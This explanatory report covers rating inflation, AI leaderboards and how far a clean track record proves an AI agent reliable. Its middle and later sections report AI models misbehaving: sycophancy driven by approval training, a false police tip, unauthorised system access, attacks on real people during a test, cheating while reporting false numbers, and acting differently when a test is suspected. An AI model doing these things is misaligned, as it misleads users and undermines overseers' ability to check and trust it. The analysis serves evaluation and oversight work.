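Ratings can spread out more without becoming more informative, since people could be choosing between the favourable answers more or less at random. Garg and Johari therefore used their results to simulate how quickly a platform would learn workers' true quality, and found that well-chosen answer options could speed this up substantially. But a trial of new wording can't show how long the benefit would last. If employers begin to worry that anything except "among the best" will lose a worker jobs, ratings on this scale could inflate too.

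### Which repairs have the best evidence?

More honest ratings are useful only if they lead people to make better choices or sellers to do better work. The table ranks the repairs by the strength of the evidence that they had effects like these.

| Repair | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank sellers by positive ratings per sale | Randomised experiment on eBay | Buyers were more likely to return |
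| Hire beginners and rate them publicly | Randomised experiment on oDesk | Beginners found more work later |
| Stop sellers from rating buyers negatively | Before-and-after comparison on eBay | Satisfaction rose by 0.058 stars, with no increase in sellers leaving |
| Offer more specific answers | Randomised trial on a labour market, then simulations | Ratings were much less inflated; benefits to the market were only simulated |
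| Reveal both reviews at once | Randomised experiment on Airbnb | Less retaliation and slightly lower ratings, but no detectable benefit to the market |
| Act against forged reviews | Temporary change of policy on Amazon | Manipulation had a large effect on sales; lasting enforcement remains untested |
| Charge for new names, or allow one per person | Mathematical argument | No field test |
| Pay for reviews | Randomised experiment on Airbnb | More reviews, but no gain in revenue and some worse matches |

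The top two repairs rank close together. Pallais measured what happened to the workers themselves, but helping beginners this way costs money for each beginner. A platform that already records its sales can rank sellers by positive ratings per sale at almost no extra cost, provided it can keep sellers from gaming the measure.

Paying for reviews ranks last because it had disappointing results in a very large experiment, and the experiment's size makes those results harder to dismiss. It might still work on a site where new sellers wait months for a second customer. Asking customers for specific answers has weaker evidence than the eBay rule change, but it is easy to try, and a platform can test it on a random group of customers before changing the review form for everyone.

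## How are AI systems rated now, and do those ratings have the same faults?

Few people rate AI systems with stars. An overseer who wants to compare them will mostly find leaderboards, test results that companies publish about their own products and, for agents, new public registries.

| Kind of score | Who judges | What counts | Who can leave results out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference leaderboard | Anyone who visits the site | Which of two answers a visitor prefers | Developers, while a model is unreleased |
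| Thumbs-up button | Users who choose to click | Whether a user liked an answer | Users who don't click, and the company, which holds the data |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | Freelance projects done at least as well as a professional did them | Developers who test their own models |
| Seller's own test | The seller | Whatever the seller chooses | The seller |
| Public agent registry | Almost anyone with an account | Any number, on any scale | Anyone, since nobody has to leave feedback |

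### How votes become a ranking

The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena counts only the votes people cast before they learn which models they are comparing.

Having voters choose between answers from two anonymous models removes some of the causes of reputation inflation. Voters can't give every model five stars, because preferring one answer means rejecting the other. They also have little reason to feel guilty about rejecting a model they can't identify, and the model can't retaliate.

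Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that people also use to rank sports teams and video game players. Each AI model has a score *R*, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400)).

Arena chooses the scores that make the votes people cast most probable. IT之家 reported that in the ranking for the third week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. The gap is 24 points, so voters should prefer Carbon's answer to Fable's in 53.4% of comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.06))).

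The formula also lets Arena compare models that have never been paired in a vote. If A beats B in 60% of votes, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the formula multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works only if preferences carry over from one pair to the next in this way and the votes are a fair sample.

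The scores are purely relative. If Arena added 100 points to every model's score, every predicted percentage would stay the same, so a score of 1527 doesn't show how often Carbon is right. A model can win a vote even when both answers are wrong.

### What wins a vote

People in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were more confident in longer explanations, and Arena's voters seem to prefer longer answers too. In 2024 Arena's researchers added the length and formatting of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much each affected the vote. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold text, and several models changed rank when the researchers corrected for style. This correction can go too far, because some long answers win by including more of what the voter needed.

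Developers can train a model to suit these tastes. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Arena said that this was a version customised "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version Meta released to the public ranked about 32nd when Arena added it. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human judgments of AI answers, the customised version responded to the question "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but didn't answer it.

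Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial interest in criticising a leaderboard that gets its votes for free. The 52% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two careful judges will disagree about half the time when two answers are about equally good. In one case, voters had preferred an answer that invented something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. This is more worrying than the 52%, because a voter could have looked up the line.

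### Which scores developers publish

Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model under codenames, then published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

A developer who enters several copies of a model and keeps the best score can gain by luck alone. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so two identical entries should differ by about 12 points on average. With the same margin, a developer who entered 27 identical copies and kept the best score would gain about 21 points on average. That is almost as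 large as the gap between first and seventh place in November 2026, although entries with more votes would have smaller margins and so gain less.

Arena replied, correctly, that the two copies' scores differed by no more than the expected error. It calculated that a developer who tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain only about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new visitors voted. It rejected a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed.

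New votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't change what voters like. If the 27 versions really differ, the developer learns which one voters prefer and can release it. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if voters reward accuracy, but if they also reward length, private testing helps developers find the version that gains most from it. Willison complained that Arena's first replies didn't address the hidden scores, which would have helped the public see how well each developer was doing.

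Developers can also train on what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data, and the win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when 70% of the data came from Arena. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI to judge answers to 500 fixed questions, so it can't show how people would vote. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. But in its reply, Arena didn't dispute that developers could test many versions and publish one score.

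Under Arena's policy of April 2026, developers can still test several versions before release and withdraw them, and Arena gives them the results privately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that if a developer releases a model tested this way, Arena will label its score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The label warns readers that luck may have affected the score, but they can't see the scores of the versions the developer dropped.

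Arena now earns money from AI developers whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena sells them to AI developers and other businesses, and investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. None of this shows that Arena favours its customers, but its users have to consider whether a developer has paid the people who calculate the scores, a concern that eBay's users didn't have about sellers.

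### When approval trains the model

AI companies also collect ratings inside their own products, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and can use them to train the next version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

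OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

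Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.67. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.775 to 0.70, and training will produce more flattery. The two answers tie at 40%, so a developer could raise the weight on approval several times without seeing any harm before one more small increase makes the flattering answer win.

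OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

So the update passed the test of user approval but made the answers worse. OpenAI doesn't give figures for either change. It also altered several things at once, including how the model used its memory of each user, and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem.

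This is a different fault from reputation inflation. Employers on the freelance marketplace gave five stars to workers they privately wouldn't hire again, whereas ChatGPT's users may have sincerely liked what they read. If so, their ratings were already candid, and asking for more candor wouldn't have helped. If the invoice manager clicks thumbs-up whenever a note is reassuring, and the seller trains on those clicks, the next version may write more reassuring notes without paying any more suppliers correctly.

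### Counting finished work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring what an overseer needs to know. It uses real freelance projects that professionals had already been paid to do. An AI agent attempts each project, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

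Unlike an Arena score, this figure is measured against a fixed standard. If every agent got worse, Arena's rankings could stay the same, but the Remote Labor Index would fall. The index also shows how often agents fail. Even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

The Remote Labor Index can also separate systems that Arena voters rate alike. In Arena's November ranking, Fable 5.2 had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model. On the index, it scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5, which is newer than Opus 4.6. The most likely reason is that most chat requests have become too easy to distinguish the leading models, while a freelance project still gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Voters who spend a minute reading the answers also can't check much.

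The index still depends on people's judgment, and evaluators may disagree about whether a design is as good as a professional's. Like other benchmark scores, 41.3% doesn't measure how often an agent would pay the right supplier. It also doesn't measure how much damage a failed attempt would do. Anthropic published the figure for its own model, and a developer with a disappointing score could withhold it.

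Arena has also started to count some outcomes. Its new alignment ranking looks at whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to IT之家. Such counts are only as accurate as the method for spotting failures. One of Arena's scores for agents measures how reliably they run commands on a computer. The simple rules behind it had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026. Arena now has an AI model judge each command instead, so somebody needs to check that model's verdicts too.

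### A seller's "trust rate"

Some companies test their own agents and publish the results. In September 2026 Wajo, which sells a personal assistant called Fo, announced that Fo had a "trust rate" of 94%. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) defines this rate as the share of test runs in which the assistant did nothing its user hadn't agreed to, so it doesn't measure anyone's trust.

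The tests take place in a simulated world of businesses and people. In a typical trap, the user hasn't approved a draft for sending but says "see what Dana thinks", and the assistant should ask before sending it. Each trap has a matching control in which the user gives permission, so an assistant can't score well on both by refusing everything. Wajo compared Fo with three AI models that had the same tools but only basic instructions, and with the open-source agent OpenClaw.

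| Result | Fo | Three basic models | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps: did nothing unapproved (the "trust rate") | 94% | 59–75% | 74% |
| Traps: did nothing unapproved and reached the goal | 85% | 48–66% | 50% |
| Risky moments within ordinary errands: did nothing unapproved and reached the goal | 61% | 38–52% | 43% |
| Ordinary errands: completed | 71% | 50–64% | 42% |
| Controls: went ahead when allowed | 91% | 94–95% | 92% |

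Fo leads in every row except the last, but its advertised figure is the highest of its five figures. Someone who hands over an errand wants it done without any unapproved action, and Fo's closest figure for that is 61%. Fo also relied more on its simulated user, which replied 0.82 times per trap run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for the basic models.

Wajo did much of this well. It published raw counts, chose its main comparison before running the tests, and acknowledged that it hadn't checked its AI grader against human raters. But Wajo makes Fo, and it also wrote the traps, picked the rivals and decided which violations were serious. Its staff read all the violations the grader flagged and concluded that none of Fo's was a clear harm, while each of the basic models had 15 to 34 that were. They may be right, but an outside evaluator would have had less reason to read Fo's mistakes generously.

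The choice of traps in a test may matter more than the grading. The announcement, Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), lists news reports of rival assistants sharing private details or sending unapproved emails, and says that Wajo built all these situations into its tests and that Fo is designed to catch them. A company that designs a product and its test around the same list of mistakes should expect a good score. The paper reports that Fo's safeguards didn't cover accepting meetings on the user's behalf, and that Fo accepted them as readily as it did with the safeguards switched off.

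The announcement's chart also includes two commercial rivals, Muse and Instinct. Wajo couldn't test them because their makers offer no way to run them in its simulated world, so it placed them "by judgment". A reader who glances at the chart could easily mistake a competitor's guess for a measurement. Wajo plans to publish its tests, which would let others run them and add traps that Fo's designers hadn't thought of.

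### Public registries for agents

Ratings also need to stay linked to the right agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, like an aircraft's registration number. People who deal with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as safety certificates or past incidents.

*ERC-8004*, Ethereum's proposed standard for listing AI agents publicly on blockchains, describes three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number that links to a file describing what the agent does. The reputation registry stores feedback, and the validation registry would store independent checks of the agent's work.

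A user leaves feedback by sending a number and can add two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". The contract blocks the agent's registered owner and operators from rating it, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Users can attach proof of a payment or a task, but the registry doesn't require or check it.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined all the registrations and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file listing at least one service. Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback had no evidence of a payment or task. On Base, which had the most feedback, 94% of reviewers had never made a payment of the kind these agents usually accept.

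An average of this feedback is often meaningless because the numbers measure different things. Some are ratings out of five or 100, some are yes-or-no answers, and hundreds are an agent's revenue in dollars. Even ratings labeled "review" use both five-point and 100-point scales, so a four could mean very good or terrible.

The scores are also very cheap to manipulate. Suppose an agent has four ratings that average 80, and customers look for at least 90. Four more ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90. Since the registry accepts almost any number, a single rating of 130 would do the same. A rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, whereas a forged review with a refunded purchase cost the seller $14 in the earlier example.

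Many reviewers may be working together. The study flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, because their accounts belonged to groups that had received their first funds from a common source. A shared source isn't proof of fraud, since one platform might fund the accounts of many genuine users. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Without the flagged feedback, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

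These accounts didn't always inflate scores. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings typically raised the average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by nine on BNB Smart Chain. The median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received only 70 cents. The incentive to cheat will grow if agents start to handle larger sums, and *AgentValve* warns that a buyer who relies on such a score when paying has no built-in limit on the loss.

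A registered identity can also outlast the agent that earned its ratings. The owner can sell the identity or link it to a new description, and the old feedback remains. A firm could therefore look up an invoice agent with hundreds of good ratings and get different software from a different seller.

The validation registry is the part of the standard most like a track record, because it would hold the results of independent checks. But the researchers found no working version on any of the three blockchains, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left the registry out because it held too little data to study.

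## How much can a clean record prove about an AI agent?

Suppose a firm has a complete log of an agent's work with independently checked outcomes, which the public registries lack, and it shows that the agent paid all 200 of its invoices correctly. The agent may never make a mistake, but an agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong also has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of getting 200 in a row right. So a clean record can show that an agent is unlikely to fail more often than some limit, but not that it never fails.

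### The limit after a run of successes

To find this limit, statisticians ask how bad an agent could be before its clean record became too lucky to believe. Suppose every task has the same chance of failure, *p*, and one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* tasks without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, a record is too lucky if its chance is below 5%, so the limit is the value of *p* at which

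(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 200 invoices it is 1.49%. For large *n*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because 0.05 is almost exactly *e*⁻³, so 0.05^(1/*n*) is about *e*^(−3/*n*), which is close to 1 − 3/*n*.

| Tasks without a failure | Exact 95% bound | 3/*n* | Time needed at 500 invoices a month |
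|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | Less than a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 3 days |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 2 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 5 years |

The bound is a cautious worst case, and the agent's failure rate is probably lower. A manager who starts from the flat prior of the Beta-Binomial rule would expect a failure rate of about 0.5% after 200 clean invoices, but should still see only an even chance that the next 200 will all be right.

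A record with a few failures is still useful, but each failure raises the upper bound on the agent's error rate. One wrong payment in 200 raises the bound from 1.5% to about 2.3%. With the six wrong payments in the original example, it is about 5.8%.

### Rare failures

The last row of the table is discouraging. A firm needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure to show that an agent fails on fewer than one task in 10,000. If the agent fails once, the firm needs about 47,000 tasks in total.

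Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Some safety-critical systems must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Such requirements prompted Littlewood and Strigini (1993) to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They argued in the 1993 paper that engineers often cannot meet the most demanding requirements, and more often cannot show that they have met them. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but includes a warning that very high reliability is hard to show this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

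In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

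One way around the problem is to count a more frequent event. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Many crashes kill no one because of seat belts and air bags, which driverless cars would still have. From RAND's graph, Bishop estimated that about a million miles would be needed, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

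A manager whose AI agent handles invoices could count misread due dates, which will show up long before a payment to a fraudster does. But these small errors help predict large ones only if both have the same causes. An agent that reads every date correctly could still accept forged bank details.

### Choosing the best record

A firm that compares several agents will naturally prefer one with a spotless record. The more agents it compares, though, the more likely it is to find one that has simply been lucky. Suppose 20 agents each fail on 5% of tasks. Each has a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of completing 50 tasks without a failure, so the chance that at least one of them does is

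1 − (1 − 0.077)²⁰ ≈ 80%.

The firm would probably find a spotless agent, and it would be no better than the other 19.

Picking the winner this way also makes the 95% bound unreliable. For a single agent, 50 clean tasks give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. If all 20 agents actually fail a little more often than that, each has just under a 5% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one of them has a clean record is about 64%. The firm would then be relying on a bound that is too low.

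The firm can correct for this by dividing the 5% cut-off by the number of agents. With 20 agents and 50 tasks, the bound becomes 1 − (0.05/20)^(1/50), or 11.3%, nearly twice the uncorrected bound. A simpler remedy is to give the chosen agent new tasks and count only those. This also works when the firm doesn't know how many candidates there were. That is common, because a seller can try many versions and publish the results of only one, as some developers did on Arena.

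A seller can also choose where a record begins, and any agent's record is clean if it starts after the agent's last mistake. If an agent fails on 2% of tasks, a log of 2,000 tasks has about an even chance of containing 200 successes in a row. If the seller advertised only that stretch, it would appear to support an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, which is below the true rate.

### Failures that nobody noticed

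A log can be clean because the agent made no mistakes or because nobody found them. Suppose the firm's checks catch a share *d* of failures. The log then records failures at a rate of *p* × *d*, and the rule of three limits only that product. The bound on the true failure rate becomes

*p* ≤ 3 / (*n* × *d*).

With 200 clean invoices, the bound is 3% if the checks catch half of all wrong payments and 15% if they catch a tenth.

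A firm can't work out *d* from a clean log, but it can measure it by planting mistakes. If the firm adds 20 wrong payments to the accountant's pile and the accountant finds 16, *d* is about 80%, and the bound for 200 clean invoices is 1.9%. Twenty is a small sample, so the true share could be as low as 60%, which would raise the bound to 2.5%. Anthropic ran a test of this kind with planted commands, and the testers refused only 13.6% of them. If the manager's approvals were the only check on payments and caught mistakes at that rate, the bound on the failure rate after 200 clean invoices would be 11%.

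Failures can also stay hidden for months. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and that the model filled in a form indicating it might have information about the case. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026) and told the police in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

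Anyone who reviewed the model's record in August would have seen no sign of this failure. The police were the most likely to complain, but they didn't, because the website's tip system had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. This also limited the harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists wrongly submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

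Because of such delays, an overseer should be wary of counting recent successes. If wrong payments can take two months to surface, a firm with 3,000 clean invoices from the past six months can rely on only the first 2,000, which raises its upper bound on the error rate from 0.1% to 0.15%.

A search for failures can also leave out part of the log. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. A much wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is weak evidence of how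 many unknown ones a scan would catch. A scan that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

Even when a check catches a failure, people may dismiss it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in which automated graders flagged some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The model's account was convincing enough that peralice first suspected bugs in the graders, but then found that the code contained different numbers from those the model had reported using. An overseer who settles disputed cases by reading the agent's notes could be misled in the same way and delete real failures from the log.

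### What has to stay the same

All these bounds hold only if the agent's next tasks are like its last ones. Suppose the 200 clean invoices included 190 from known suppliers and ten from new ones. For new suppliers alone, the bound on the error rate is 26%. While they send only 5% of the invoices, this has little effect on the overall error rate. But if the firm expands abroad and new suppliers send half the invoices, 13% of all payments could go wrong, and that would still be consistent with the log.

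Letting an agent act without approval can change the mix of tasks it faces. Fraudsters who learn that a firm's agent pays invoices without human approval have good reason to send the firm more forged ones. The agent's record from the months when a manager signed off on every payment would then come from an easier job than the one it does now.

The agent has to stay the same too. A record belongs to a particular model with particular instructions and tools, and the seller may change any of them. If the seller replaces the model every two months and the firm handles 500 invoices a month, no version handles more than 1,000. The bound for any one version can't fall below 0.3%, however many years the firm has used the product. Results from the old version are some evidence about the new one, since the two probably have a lot in common, but the manager can't work out from the log how much weight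 to give them.

### Failing together

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose two agents each get 1% of payments wrong on average. The first makes mistakes at random, about five in every 500 invoices, so the manager will almost certainly see one within a month. The second makes no mistakes until a popular billing program changes its invoice layout, and then the agent misreads all 500 invoices that month. If there is a 1% chance of such a change each month, the second agent has an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of finishing a year without a mistake. The log would then contain 6,000 clean invoices, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the error rate, a twentieth of the true average.

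Running ten copies of the agent would fill the log ten times as fast, but wouldn't help much with this problem, because all ten would misread the new layout. The manager needs a wider variety of layouts. If 1,000 clean invoices came from only 20 suppliers, and the agent can either read a supplier's layout or can't, the log contains only 20 independent tests. They give an upper bound of 14% for the share of layouts the agent can't read, while 1,000 independent tests would give 0.3%.

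Correlated failures also weaken the common precaution of having a second agent check the first. If the first agent gets 1% of payments wrong and the second misses 5% of those errors, one wrong payment in 2,000 gets through. If both run on the same model and the second misses half the errors, one in 200 gets through. Safety engineers have long tried to reduce this risk by using several versions of a program with different designs. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that this makes systems somewhat more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much.

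Buying the second agent from another company should help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. This suggests that models from different companies can share a fault, but it doesn't show how often they would make the same mistake on the same invoice.

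### When the agent may know it is a test

If an agent behaves differently during tests, a clean test record may not describe its ordinary work. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model acts as intended), according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model that suspects it is being tested sometimes seems to behave differently. peralice gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They do show how a new version can change both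 how often a model misbehaves and how well a test can reveal it.

Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

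An overseer therefore can't correct a test score by subtracting a few points, and developers' reports don't yet provide the information needed to do better. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

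The best remedy is to build the record from real work, under the conditions that will apply once the agent has more freedom. If the agent is told that a manager will review every payment, its record shows only how it behaves when told that. Once the manager stops reviewing every payment, an accountant can check a random sample, chosen after the payments have gone out so that the agent can't tell which ones will be checked. Checking 10% of 500 invoices a month covers 600 a year. If all 600 were paid correctly, the bound on the error rate for unsupervised payments is 0.5%.

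### Where a record is enough, and what to add where it isn't

These difficulties matter much less for tasks that are frequent and easy to check, and where mistakes do little harm. An agent that fails on 10% of tasks has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 of them cleanly, so a few days' work will expose most bad agents. A firm also often doesn't need a very low failure rate. If a wrong payment costs $100, a failure rate of at most 1.5% means an expected loss of at most $1.50 per invoice, which is less than the $5 it costs to check one.

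Overseers also rarely start from complete ignorance. *Driving to safety* examines what can be learned just from miles driven, but a later mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that nobody puts a car on the road without first taking many precautions. How confident people should be after seeing a car drive safely depends heavily on how confident they had reason to be beforehand.

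Suppose an agent has a safeguard that should stop it from paying unknown accounts. If the safeguard works, the agent never pays them, but if it is faulty, 1% of the agent's payments go to them. A manager who starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely should still put the chance of a fault at 12% after 200 clean payments. If an engineer's inspection of the code had already lowered the manager's estimate to 5%, the same 200 payments would lower it to 0.7%. The lower figure depends on a sound inspection, and a seller's assurance is no substitute for one.

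When failures are rare but severe, staged tests can provide evidence that would take decades to gather from ordinary work. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 contains forged bank details. If a firm sent the agent 300 staged forgeries and it rejected them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for forgeries would be 1%. Paid forgeries would then make up at most one in 100,000 invoices. To show that from ordinary work alone, the firm would need about 300,000 clean invoices, which would take 50 years at 500 a month. This works only if the staged forgeries are as convincing as real ones and the agent does not treat them differently because they look like a test. According to GlobalSpec, RAND's report suggests supplementing road tests with methods that include scenario testing, simulators and pilot studies.

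A firm can also limit the damage without predicting the agent's behaviour. The bank can refuse any transfer above $1,000 or to an account that isn't on an approved list, provided the agent can't change the limit or the list. If the bank also allows at most ten payments a day, the agent can't lose more than $10,000 in a day, whatever its record. After its own incident, UK AISI concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that test environments must likewise prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

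A record without complaints proves little when failures can take years to surface. An agent that drafts contracts may leave out a clause that nobody misses until a dispute five years later. Early on, almost none of these failures have been caught, so even 1,000 contracts without a complaint put almost no upper limit on the failure rate. A lawyer still has to read the contracts, or at least a random sample of them, and the record should consist of the lawyer's findings.

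## How could an agent's freedom be tied to a verified record?

Once a firm has a record of an agent's checked payments, it has to decide how much freedom to give the agent based on that record. Managers who decide this case by case are likely to be inconsistent, since people react too weakly to most results and give recent ones extra weight. The firm can avoid some of this inconsistency by writing down a rule before the agent starts. No published trial seems to have tested a complete rule. Experiments support some of its parts, while others have worked only in similar settings or are supported only by argument.

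### Settling the terms first

The firm starts by listing its types of invoice and defining a correct payment for each. Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, whoever delegates it has to split it into pieces they can check. For an invoice, the pieces are the supplier, the amount, the purchase order and the account, and each has a right answer. A goal like "Keep our suppliers happy" can't be split this way, so no record could justify letting the agent pursue it freely.

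This part of the scheme rests on argument. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, matches each dimension of Tomašev and colleagues' framework to a technical mechanism, and notes that the framework left implementation open. This mapping makes it more plausible that software could enforce such terms, but not that firms using those terms would lose less money.

The terms also take effort to set up. Tomašev and colleagues suggest skipping them for short, predictable tasks of little importance, where the setup would take more effort than the task is worth. A firm that pays 20 invoices a month, at $4 a check, spends only $80 a month on reading every invoice and should probably keep doing so.

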